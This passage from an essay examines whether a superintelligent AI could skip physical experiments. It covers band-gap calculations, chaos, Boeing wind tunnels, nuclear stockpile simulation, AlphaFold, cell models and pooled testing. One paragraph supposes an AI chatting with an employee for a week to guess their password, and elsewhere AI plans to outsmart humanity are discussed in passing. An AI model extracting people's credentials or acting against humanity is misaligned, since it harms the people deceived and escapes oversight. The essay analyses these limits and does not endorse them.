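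The corrected method is not yet accurate to 1%. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, its average error was 0.30 eV, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two of the best forms of DFT. For a gap of 1.5 eV, a 1% error would be 0.015 eV, twenty times smaller. Großmann and colleagues also had to restrict the more computationally demanding versions of GW to crystals with at most six atoms in the unit cell. Even then, the best version failed to finish for 70 of 171 materials, mostly because the computers ran out of memory or time. The whole project took several million processor-hours.

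Part of the remaining error comes from the experiments. The best version was accurate enough to flag measurements that looked wrong, so a calculation can sometimes correct a measurement. But Großmann and colleagues could justify trusting it over a doubtful measurement only because it had agreed with so many good ones.

An approximate method can still save most of the laboratory work. Someone looking for a new solar-cell material might start with a thousand candidates, discard 90% of them with a quick calculation, discard 90% of the rest with a slower one, and make only the last ten. An error of 0.3 eV in the calculated band gap matters little when discarding materials whose gaps are 2 eV from the target. It matters much more if the AI can make only one attempt. Luise and colleagues report that this kind of screening often passes too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction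 fail.

### More accuracy, or only more speed?

When titotal wrote about band gaps, researchers mostly used machine learning to speed up such calculations. They would run DFT on many small systems, train a model on the results, and use it to predict what DFT would give for a larger system, which can save an enormous amount of time. But a model trained on DFT inherits DFT's errors, as Luise and colleagues point out, so an AI that relied on such models would work faster but make the same errors. titotal allowed that machine learning might one day improve the exchange-correlation functional itself, which would make DFT more accurate.

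Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, have since done this. Their functional, Skala, is a neural network with about 385,000 adjustable numbers. It takes the electron density and a few related quantities at each point and learns how the surroundings of that point affect the energy. The team trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules, nearly all of which came from much more compute-intensive calculations on small systems.

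On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's overall error in computed energies is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best established functional it was compared with has an error of 3.2, and the computation it needs grows as *N*⁴ with system size *N*, while Skala's grows as *N*³. Skala therefore improves accuracy without the usual increase in computation, and it has kept improving as the team added more varied training data.

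That is strong evidence that better ideas can replace computing power. It is also evidence that they can replace some experiments, because the team needed no new measurements, though it relied on earlier ones that had shown the computationally demanding methods to be accurate to about one kilocalorie per mole. Chemists call an error of that size "chemical accuracy" and aim for it because small errors in energy have large effects. On a standard set of reaction barriers, the energies that molecules must overcome to react, Skala has an average error of 1.75 kilocalories per mole. A reaction's speed depends exponentially on its barrier, so at room temperature an error of that size changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 19.

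Skala performs worst where it has little training data. Its training set contains only minimal information on transition metals such as iron and copper, which many catalysts and enzymes depend on. It also lacks data on strongly correlated systems, in which the electrons' movements depend on each other so strongly that the usual computationally intensive methods fail too. Luise and colleagues write that producing such data at scale will require scientific and computational advances. Skala also still uses an older correction formula for the weak attraction between unbonded molecules, which helps to hold a drug in its target.

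Skala's training data also contained no crystals. In a test from September 2026, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, found that it predicted the energies of 13 forms of ice very well. Its average error on the band gaps of 15 materials was 0.43 eV, far better than LDA's 1.41 eV and close to the best of the functionals that need more computation. But when they compared its predictions with measured crystals in another test, it had put the atoms too close together in all ten solids, by a little under 2% on average. So the network had learned something general about electrons, but not enough to be trusted on every property of a new kind of material.

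They suggest retraining Skala on accurate calculations for crystals, and list neural wavefunctions as one possible source. In a neural wavefunction, a network computes the wavefunction's value for any arrangement of the electrons, so nobody has to store all 10^84 values. Researchers can train it without experimental data because of a theorem that no trial wavefunction has a lower average energy than the true lowest-energy state. Any training that lowers the energy therefore brings it closer to the true value. This accuracy takes much more computation than DFT, so the main use of neural wavefunctions here would be to provide training data for faster methods.

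A quantum computer might avoid the exponential count. Ten quantum bits, or qubits, are enough to represent one electron's position on the 1,000-point grid, so 280 could represent the 28 electrons of the salt unit. These qubits would have to be nearly free of errors, and each reliable qubit requires many physical ones. Finding the electrons' lowest-energy state is harder than representing them, and theorists expect some cases of that problem to be too hard for quantum computers as well. titotal thought quantum computing might work for some of chemistry but did not expect anything useful from it for many years. An AI that used this approach would need fewer experiments but more capital, because someone would have to build the machine.

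titotal argues that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and asks how people can be sure that an AI would find a good enough method within that limit. Nobody can be sure, but the limit itself is also unknown, and Skala is a reason to think that human methods were not close to it.

### Chaos

Even someone who could solve the right equation perfectly would need to know the starting conditions, and no instrument measures them perfectly. In many systems a small error at the start stays small. In a chaotic system, as Amodei noted, it grows exponentially. If the error multiplies by *g* in each unit of time, a starting error *e* reaches the size *L* that makes a forecast useless after a time

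*t* = log(*L*/*e*) ÷ log *g*

If errors grow by a factor of *g* per unit of time, a measurement ten times as precise lengthens the forecast by log 10 ÷ log *g* units. Each further tenfold improvement adds only the same amount.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper. Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely would extend the prediction by less than one and a half bounces.

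A real machine adds a second source of error, because the equations never describe it exactly. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Chaotropy, separates the two errors using a double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another. IBM researchers had filmed 21 runs of a real one. Chaotropy fitted the equations of motion to 16 runs and used the fitted equations to forecast the other five. The forecast typically stayed within a tenth of the pendulum's length for 0.91 seconds, compared with 0.50 seconds for a small neural network trained on the same film.

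Chaotropy then ran the equations twice, from starting points that differed by about as much as the camera's error. The two runs stayed close for 1.40 seconds. Since the film could not distinguish the two starting points, no forecaster who relied on it could expect to do much better than that, however intelligent. A perfect model of the pendulum would extend the forecast by about half a second. A camera ten times as precise would raise the limit to about 2.5 seconds, and one a hundred times as precise to about 3.5. (The camera's speed is disputed, which might shorten all these times by a fifth.) At about one extra second per tenfold improvement, forecasting a full minute would take more than fifty such improvements, and the camera would have to measure distances far smaller than an atom.

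The same person could confidently predict that the pendulum will be hanging straight down in an hour, because friction will have stopped it. Chaos limits only some forecasts, and engineers can still predict some of the facts they want. Similarly, Heninger and Johnson write that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system long after they can no longer predict its details. For example, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do beyond about ten days. They add that this fails for some systems, whose statistics also change unpredictably.

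Chaos limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted, but better models can still improve forecasts within that limit. Forecasters have gained about one day of useful prediction per decade, according to Chaotropy, and AI models now match or beat older models that solve equations for the atmosphere. Both start from the same observations, so where the AI models do better, the gain comes from the modelling.

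But the AI models still needed measurements. They were trained on decades of weather records, and each new forecast starts from fresh observations. The European forecasting centre receives about 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million are available for its forecasts after quality checks. An AI cut off from satellites and weather stations would still have a good model of the atmosphere, but within a couple of weeks it could predict almost nothing about the next day's weather beyond what is normal for the season.

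### Facts about the particular object

A calculation can also fail because it lacks information about the material. titotal's band gaps are for ideal crystals, but the properties of a real piece of silicon depend on its temperature, whether its atoms form a regular crystal, and which impurities it contains. One phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity more than a million times better at room temperature. We can calculate this effect from Schrödinger's equation, but not whether a particular piece of silicon contains phosphorus.

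In another of titotal's examples, an AI chats for a week with an employee who has set a password of up to ten characters, and then has one chance to guess it. If the password can contain digits and lower-case letters, there are about 36^10, or nearly four quadrillion, possible passwords. (titotal gives 10^14, which is too low.) The AI would need about 52 bits of evidence to identify a random one. People rarely choose passwords at random, so the AI could do far better than chance by learning the employee's language, age and interests. But if the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which a previous owner chose twenty years ago, the conversation contains almost no evidence about it unless the cat comes up. More thinking would not help, just as it did not help to tell Newton from Einstein in the webcam video.

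The AI might try to simulate the employee instead. That would require knowing the state of the employee's brain and everything that had affected it that week, such as the weather or an argument with a boss. Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies small differences into different behaviour. If it does, even a detailed scan would go out of date.

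In practice, missing facts are often easy to obtain. A laboratory can measure the impurities in a piece of silicon, and the AI might ask about the cat. These are still observations of the world, but they do not take years or a billion-dollar instrument. In medicine, the missing facts are harder to obtain. The makers of rentosertib could in principle calculate how tightly the molecule binds its target enzyme. But how fast 320 patients' lung function will decline over a year depends on facts about those patients that nobody has recorded, including some that nobody knows how to measure.

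### Choosing problems that are easy to compute

The main reply to these arguments is that an AI would only have to solve the problems its plan depends on, and it could choose the plan. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues this at length. It responds to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that chemistry was still hard to simulate, even after computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, because the computation required rises steeply with the size of the molecule.

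Branwen replies that the discouraging results in complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed for a computation grow with the size of the problem, mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for planning deliveries.

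Computation has been less accurate in chemistry than in route planning, and the best practical methods still miss typical band gaps by far more than 0.05%. But the reply does not depend on high accuracy everywhere, because, as Branwen observes, engineers can often change a hard problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes on the floor. Similarly, an AI that could not predict how a strongly correlated material behaves could build its device from silicon, which physicists understand very well.

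Chaos can sometimes be avoided in the same way. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, said a sensible user would ask an AI for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Branwen cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann's idea that people would learn to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict far ahead which way an untouched pencil balanced on its tip will fall, but a machine that tracks the pencil and keeps nudging it can hold it upright indefinitely.

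Heninger's pinball essay concluded that nobody can plan to play consistently well if they cannot predict the ball. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that the calculation was for an idealised table with no player, so it did not show how skilful a player could become. The critic was right on that point, since a player with flippers does not have to predict the ball 12 bounces ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* grants that chaos would limit a superhuman AI but argues that the AI could outsmart humanity anyway.

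Controlling a process instead of predicting it requires continual observation and action. A pinball player has to watch the ball and move the flippers throughout the game. Similarly, an AI that controls a chemical plant or a spreading microbe needs sensors and machinery wherever the process happens, and has to keep them running for as long as the process lasts. Control therefore gets around the limits of forecasting by using capital and continual measurement, both of which intelligence was supposed to save under the strong position.

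A designer who cannot control a process can still make the design tolerate errors. If a calculation of the energy needed to break a chemical bond might be 5% too low, the designer can supply 10% more, as long as the extra energy does not also break a neighbouring bond. Bridges have safety margins for the same reason. This approach works best when too much does no harm. It is less well suited to drugs, because the right dose has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the two are sometimes close together.

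Backup plans help too, if they fail independently of the main plan. A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only 35% of the time. With two independent ways to do each step, it succeeds 90% of the time. But an approximation tends to err in the same direction from one material to the next. In the tests described above, Skala predicted sizes that were too small for all ten solids, and LDA underestimated almost all band gaps. If an AI designed both the main plan and the backup with the same method, both could fail together, and the AI might not learn this until it built something.

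Branwen also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots would not need to solve the hardest problems to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than people. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory makes AI harmless, but it is less relevant to how many experiments a project needs. If an AI's first design for a molecule fails, the AI has to try another, even if a human chemist's design would have been much worse.

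How far a designer can avoid hard cases depends on the goal. Someone who wants to make a solar cell can choose among thousands of materials and favor those for which calculations have already matched measurements. Someone who wants to treat a lung disease can choose among molecules, but has to accept human lungs as they are. It is unclear whether designers of machines built molecule by molecule could avoid hard cases. They could pick simple, rigid parts, but would have few measurements of similar parts to check their calculations against.

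## Where has simulation replaced physical tests, and what did it need first?

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that simulation can free an AI from collecting data. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from computer chess, where programs kept improving long after they beat the best human players. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules are already a perfect simulation of the game. For most of the physical world, somebody has to build the simulation first. Lee's central claim, quoted by a reader in the newsletter's comments, is that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation."

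Another commenter accepted that a superintelligence would need outside data, but expected it to simulate the world more accurately and efficiently than human engineers do. The disagreement is therefore about how much data a good simulation needs, and how much less a better mind would need. Engineers and scientists in several fields have already replaced physical tests with simulation, or tried to, so we can look at what it took.

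### Boeing's wings

When Boeing designed the 767 around 1980, it built and tested about 77 wings. For recent models such as the 787, it needed only seven, according to Doug Ball, a Boeing chief engineer, in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). The number fell because computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates how air flows around a shape, let engineers discard most of the poor wing designs before building wind-tunnel models.

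Boeing's counts vary. Boeing (2003) reported testing "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 787. The reduction took decades and was at least fourfold, perhaps elevenfold. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) gives 38, 18 and 11 wings for later airliners, as computers and programs improved.

The total amount of wind-tunnel testing fell much less, by about half according to Ball. Boeing (2004) still expected to spend more than 15,000 hours in wind tunnels on the 787. Besides choosing a wing, engineers use tunnels to measure the forces on the chosen aircraft at thousands of combinations of speed, angle and flap setting.

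Cost explains part of this. A wind tunnel model is expensive to make, but each measurement after that is cheap. A simulation needs no physical model, but each new flight condition requires another calculation. *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) describes the choice as a trade between the cost of the first simulation and the cost of all the later ones. Computing is cheaper when engineers want a few numbers about each of many shapes, but not when they want tens of thousands about one shape.

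Boeing stopped testing altogether in one narrow area, the installation of engines. It designed the installation by computation alone for two of the engine types on later versions of the 777. Each engine housing it tried in a wind tunnel cost $150,000, and by then it had about twenty years of tunnel results from earlier housings to check its programs against.

Engineers have known the equations for airflow, the Navier–Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century. But turbulent air contains eddies of every size, from about as wide as the wing down to a fraction of a millimetre, and computers are too slow to follow them all. The standard method averages over the eddies and represents their effect with a turbulence model, a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Raj (2024), in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, explains that this often fails when the air separates from the surface,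 as it does when a wing stalls. In simulations of a tailless combat aircraft, several turbulence models in the same program gave different values for the lift at angles above 15 degrees, and none matched the wind-tunnel results.

Sometimes a simulation is wrong because it divides space too coarsely. When engineers simulated the F-22 fighter at a steep angle, the computed pressure on its tail fins fluctuated far too little. A finer grid around the fins' rounded edges brought the figures into line with wind tunnel measurements. Raj says that without such measurements it is nearly impossible to judge how good a solution is. The F-22's developers used more than 40,000 hours of wind tunnel time, and the newer F-35's developers used more than 48,000.

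A program that simulated every eddy in the airflow would need no turbulence model, and so no experiments to adjust one. Raj reports an estimate that this will become feasible for a single airliner wing around 2080, assuming computers keep improving at their historical rate. Engineers in aerodynamics therefore collect data partly because they lack computing power. A superhuman intelligence might find a much better approximation and bring the date forward, but it would still have to check that the approximation worked.

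Aircraft makers also still run flight tests, which cover more than airflow. Boeing's 777-9 first flew in 2020 but has not yet entered service, and testing has slipped into 2027 because of its General Electric engines, as Dexter reported in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026). Boeing cannot learn how the engines will hold up by computing the flow over the wing, however accurately.

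### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, and then stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). At the height of the Cold War it carried out about one test a week. Since 1992 its weapons laboratories have had to judge, without exploding one, whether ageing warheads would still work. They have replaced physical tests more completely than Boeing has.

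*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the new programme, which a team led by Victor Reis planned in 1993. The laboratories would simulate the weapons in detail, check the simulations against experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspect the existing warheads more closely.

The planners could draw on what the National Academies describe as an extensive base of data and experience from more than a thousand test explosions. George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the programme uses the approach that fifty years of testing had validated. A physicist could check new simulation code by running it on an old test and comparing its output with the recorded result.

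Even so, the laboratories needed many new experiments. They built large facilities, including the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, where lasers compress small capsules of fuel until the atoms fuse. They have also carried out 34 subcritical experiments, which cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2023, officials planned to raise the rate to three a year by the end of the decade.

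The programme did not save money. Reis's team estimated that it would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing it replaced. It needed computers 10,000 times as fast as the best of 1993, and the laboratories got them on schedule by working with the computer industry. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the National Nuclear Security Administration requests $4.6 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering, up from $3.3 billion in 2026. Within that category, *LLNL FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026) lists about $233 million for simulation and computing at Livermore and more than twice as much, $579 million, for fusion experiments and an upgrade to the laser facility.

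At the programme's twentieth anniversary, officials said they understood the weapons better than when they were still testing them, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). They were praising their own programme, and nobody has run the nuclear test that would settle the question. But the official in charge of the stockpile said again in 2024 that there was no technical reason to resume explosive testing. President Trump suggested in late 2025 that the country might resume it, though the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what change of policy would follow.

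Experiments tested two of the laboratories' predictions, and both predictions fared poorly. Many experts expected the plutonium in old warheads to develop voids and swell. Scientists found no such swelling in naturally aged plutonium or in samples they had made to age faster. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most of the plutonium parts would last at least 85 years. A programme that had relied on the experts' first opinion might have replaced all the parts unnecessarily.

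The other prediction was about the laser facility. When the laboratories planned it, their best programs indicated that a capsule of fuel would ignite at a scale they could reach. No capsule had ignited by 2016. Reis and colleagues put this down partly to uneven laser light and tiny flaws in the capsules, which distorted the implosion far more than anyone had first realized. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, about one ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, made a substantial difference. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, more than a decade after it opened.

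The same programs that gave acceptable answers about existing weapons gave overly optimistic predictions for a fusion capsule that nobody had ever ignited in a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new warhead designs could lead to demands for new explosive tests. That worry makes sense if confidence in the simulations depends on staying close to tested designs.

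### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. To find that shape, a laboratory traditionally had to purify the protein, then often grow it into crystals and work out the positions of the atoms from how the crystals scattered X-rays. This could take months or years, and some proteins never formed usable crystals.

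Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In 2020 its second version entered a contest to predict newly measured structures that the organisers had withheld. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories have measured.

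AlphaFold is a neural network that learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, rather than a simulation that computes the forces between atoms and follows the chain as it folds. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing AlphaFold's training examples would cost around $17 billion. The network also learned from huge databases of protein sequences from different species. These sequences are in effect the results of a vast number of experiments that evolution had already run, and biologists only had to read them. If two distant positions in a chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

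The archive was unusually good training data, and few other parts of biology have anything comparable. Each entry paired a protein's sequence with its measured shape, which was what AlphaFold had to predict. Many laboratories had also used the same few methods and file formats for decades.

AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers know when to use another method, as Google DeepMind points out. Low scores often mark parts of the protein chain with no fixed shape. For most proteins, AlphaFold predicts only one shape, though many of them work by moving between several. It is also poor at predicting whether changing one amino acid will make a protein unstable. Later versions predict how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, but not what a drug will do to a patient.

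### Cells

Some researchers hope to build a "virtual cell" that would predict how a cell responds to a change, such as a drug or a mutation. One simple version of the problem is to predict how active every other gene in a cell will become when one gene is switched on or off. A laboratory can measure this, but humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and hundreds of types of cell.

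Several groups have trained large neural networks, known as foundation models, on the gene activity of millions of single cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one test, the models could learn from cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes one at a time and 62 pairs of genes together. The models then had to predict the effect of activating 62 other pairs.

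The simple method for pairs added the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by two units, and activating gene B raises it by one, the method predicts that activating both will raise it by three. It cannot predict any interaction between A and B, which is the main reason to study pairs, yet none of the seven models beat the simple methods.

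Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models. *Systema* tested three leading methods on ten datasets and found that a baseline did about as well by predicting the average of all the altered cells, whichever gene the experimenters had changed. This suggests that much of what the models had learned was how altered cells in general differ from untouched ones, and little was specific to the gene. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a single stimulus.

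*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reviews the comparisons and notes that several recent ones use other measures of success, on which the foundation models do better. It concludes that "the jury is still out" and that the right measure depends on what the prediction is for.

The virtual-cell models had data on millions of cells, but unlike AlphaFold's data, most of it bore only indirectly on what they had to predict. Most of the cells were undisturbed, while the models had to predict how cells respond to interference. Direct measurements of that response came from a small number of experiments, and *Systema*'s ten datasets covered only five lines of laboratory-grown cells.

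### Robots

In robotics, simulation mostly replaces practice on physical robots. A robot's control program, called a policy, may need years of trial and error to learn a task. In simulation, thousands of robots can practise at once without any hardware breaking.

In 2019 OpenAI trained a policy to solve a Rubik's Cube with one robotic hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary algorithm chose the moves, and the policy controlled the fingers. Nobody could simulate the contact between fingers and cube accurately, so the researchers randomly varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other features, since a policy that could cope with all those simulated worlds might also cope with the real one. This partly worked on the real hand, where the best policy completed two out of ten attempts from a difficult scramble and got at least halfway in six.

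In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel reported that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift's control policy learned to fly in simulation in under an hour on a single workstation. But the researchers first had to fly a real drone around the track, measure how its movements and its camera-based estimates of its position differed from the simulator's, and correct the simulator for the differences. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions, at a race in Abu Dhabi.

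Swift needed very little real data, which counts against the idea that simulation always needs a lot. But drones are relatively easy to simulate, because engineers already had a good model of how rotors push air and a drone in normal flight doesn't touch other objects. A robot hand depends on friction and on how surfaces give way under pressure, which are hard to model and vary between objects. Swift also relied on conditions staying as they were in training. The researchers warned that it could fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots can.

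OpenAI's random variation replaces measurements with training across a range of possible values. For example, the policy learns to handle cubes of varying slipperiness, so nobody has to measure the real one. This uses much more computing and often makes the robot more cautious than it would be if it were trained on the true figure. It also works only if the real value lies within the range, and someone has to know enough about the world to choose that range.

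### Would a better mind have needed less data?

Simulation has replaced physical tests most successfully where new cases resembled ones that people had already measured. Boeing could skip tests of some engine housings after two decades of testing others, and AlphaFold could predict the structures of new proteins after training on 170,000 known ones. Predictions were less reliable for stalled wings, untried fusion capsules and genes that nobody had switched on before. This record fits Lee's argument well.

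But the record comes entirely from human engineers and the programs they designed. It shows how much data they had, which may be far more than they needed. Biologists did not choose the archive's proteins to train a neural network, and nobody planned the 1,054 nuclear tests as the minimum needed to calibrate a computer program.

AlphaFold offers a rare chance to test how much data a good design needs, because other researchers have rebuilt it. They trained versions of OpenFold, an open copy of the system, on smaller sets of structures. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, it was nearly as accurate. A good design can thus work with a fraction of the data, which gives some support to the commenter who expected a superintelligence to simulate better than people. At $100,000 a structure, though, 10,000 structures would still cost a billion dollars. The versions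 trained on less data also used the sequence databases and a design that DeepMind had developed with the whole archive of structures available. A better mind might have thought of that design without the archive, but it would still have needed measured structures to find out that the design worked.

A better physicist might have realised in the 1990s that small flaws would matter at the laser facility, and warned that ignition was less certain than the programs suggested. Reis and colleagues credit the later explanation of the failed prediction partly to full three-dimensional simulations, which the planners could not run, and partly to much sharper instruments. Thought alone could not have revealed the flaws in a particular capsule, so the better physicist might have avoided the false confidence but still been unable to predict the experiment's result.

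Cells are the hardest case to interpret. If seven different models do no better than addition, the existing data may contain little more than addition can extract. Or all seven models may be badly designed, and a superhuman intelligence would find interactions in the same data that they missed. Repeating an experiment would help somewhat. If two repeats agree with each other much better than the predictions agree with either, there is something left to predict. But to show that it could have been predicted from the old data, someone would have to build a model that did so.

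Anyone can download the Protein Data Bank, so an AI with no money could use the results of experiments that cost other people billions of dollars. It could not do the same with Boeing's wind tunnel measurements, which belong to the company, or with the detailed records of nuclear tests, which are secret. No records exist for a kind of machine that nobody has built. To simulate one, an AI would have to make the first measurements itself, though it could choose them much more carefully than the people who collected the existing data chose theirs.

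## Can fewer, better-chosen experiments do the same work?

The number of tests people run depends partly on how easy the tests are to run. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes. Software engineers can change a program in minutes, so they try things all the time and fix whatever breaks. Nobody can easily repair a probe after launch, so its designers spend a long time getting it right and equip it with instruments general enough for experiments people think of later. People can clearly manage with fewer tests when they have to. But engineers also test a probe for months on the ground, in vacuum chambers and on vibrating tables, so some of the testing is done before launch rather than avoided.

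Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways for an AI to economise once it has learned what it can from existing data:

- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, rough tests in parallel
- ask several questions in one experiment, and do the extra thinking needed to untangle the results
- build instruments that run the experiments faster
- build something that works whichever hypothesis is true

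Faster tests can guide experiments well. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes an automated system for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by knocking atoms off a solid block so that they settle on a surface. After each film, the system quickly measured how sharply the film began to absorb light, because defects make the onset more gradual, and used the result to choose the next growing conditions. The researchers then applied the best conditions to a different base crystal without further tuning and made the first single-crystal films of this kind grown by the method.

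Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a better instrument could be a bacterium that responds to radio signals, which a fast AI could direct without waiting for slow humans. Designing such a bacterium would take experiments too, so it would be worthwhile only if the AI had many more to run afterwards. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They write that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. But the whole project finished only two years (13%) early and $300 million (10%) under budget, and the improved equipment was also capital.

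Building for every possibility gets difficult quickly as the number of unknowns grows. If a design depends on three independent unknowns, each with ten possible values, it has to work for 1,000 combinations.

### Bits per test

The bits introduced earlier, each of which doubles the odds, can measure how much a test is worth. Picking out one of *n* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *n* bits. A reliable test that comes out "yes" with probability *p* supplies on average

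bits per test = *p* × log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

This equals one bit when yes and no are equally likely, and almost nothing when the experimenter is nearly sure of the answer beforehand.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate molecules and knows that exactly one of them works. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits of information. If the laboratory tests the molecules one at a time, the first test will almost certainly be negative, and it provides about a hundredth of a bit on average. Finding the right molecule will take about 500 tests on average.

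The laboratory can do much better by testing mixtures:

1. Number the candidates from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, with ten digits. Candidate 613, for example, is 1001100101.
2. Prepare ten mixtures. Add a candidate to the first mixture if its first digit is 1, to the second if its second digit is 1, and so on.
3. Test all ten mixtures. Write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. The ten digits are the number of the candidate that works.

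Each mixture contains about half the candidates, so each answer gives about one bit of information. All ten tests can run in a single round, because no mixture depends on the result of another test. No intelligence could guarantee success with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine answers can form only 512 different patterns.

The economist Robert Dorfman proposed pooling in 1943 to screen American soldiers' blood for syphilis. Pooling reduces the number of tests but takes more preparation. Each candidate goes into about five mixtures, so somebody has to measure out nearly 5,000 portions, compared with about 500 when testing one at a time.

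Unreliable tests give less information. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, all ten answers will be right only 35% of the time. The formula gives 0.47 bits for *p* = 0.1, which is the information lost to errors from each one-bit answer, leaving 0.53 bits per test. The laboratory therefore needs at least 9.97 ÷ 0.53, or 19 tests, to be nearly certain of the answer. Simple methods need more. For example, repeating each of the ten tests five times and taking the majority result uses 50 tests and finds the right candidate 92% of the time. That is still a tenth as many tests as checking candidates one at a time with a perfect test, and all 50 can be run in one round.

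A test with more than two possible results can supply more than one bit. Drug companies attach a different DNA tag to each of millions of molecules, mix them all with a target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick, and read the tags on the rest. One experiment can pick out a few molecules from millions. But it shows only which molecules stick to the protein, and the company needs a DNA sequencer to read the tags.

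Thinking beforehand reduces the number of bits the laboratory has to find. Suppose an AI reads the literature and concludes that there is an even chance that the right molecule is one of a specific ten. That leaves about 7.6 bits, so the AI saves only two or three pooled tests. But if the laboratory has to test molecules one at a time, it has an even chance of finding the right one within ten tests. Good guesses are therefore most valuable where pooling does not work.

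### When pooling fails

The binary method assumes that exactly one candidate works. If candidates 1 and 2 both work, the results will point to candidate 3, which may be useless. A laboratory can design its mixtures to allow for several working candidates, but it then needs more mixtures.

Mixing is also risky when the candidates affect one another. One poisonous molecule among 500 can kill the cells in the dish and hide a cure. Two molecules that do nothing separately may work together. Even if each molecule is harmless alone, 500 of them at full strength would probably kill the cells, and at a five-hundredth of the dose the right one might have no effect.

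Some candidates can be used in only one test. A chemist can divide a powder into five portions, but an engineer who runs their only prototype engine until it breaks gets one result. Two values of a setting such as temperature also can't be tried in the same run, since an oven cannot be at 650 and 700 degrees at the same time.

Finally, researchers often want the best of many candidates that all work to some extent. A pool with one excellent molecule and many poor ones may give the same reading as a pool of mediocre ones. Much of engineering is like this. Many designs for a battery or a turbine blade work, some better than others.

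### When tests have to wait for each other

In some problems a laboratory has to choose between few tests and few rounds. Suppose a film forms crystals only above a certain temperature, which lies somewhere within a range of 64 degrees, and the laboratory wants to know it to within one degree. It can test the middle of the range, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. This takes six tests, but each has to wait for the one before. A laboratory with 63 ovens could test every degree at once. There are compromises in between:

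| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
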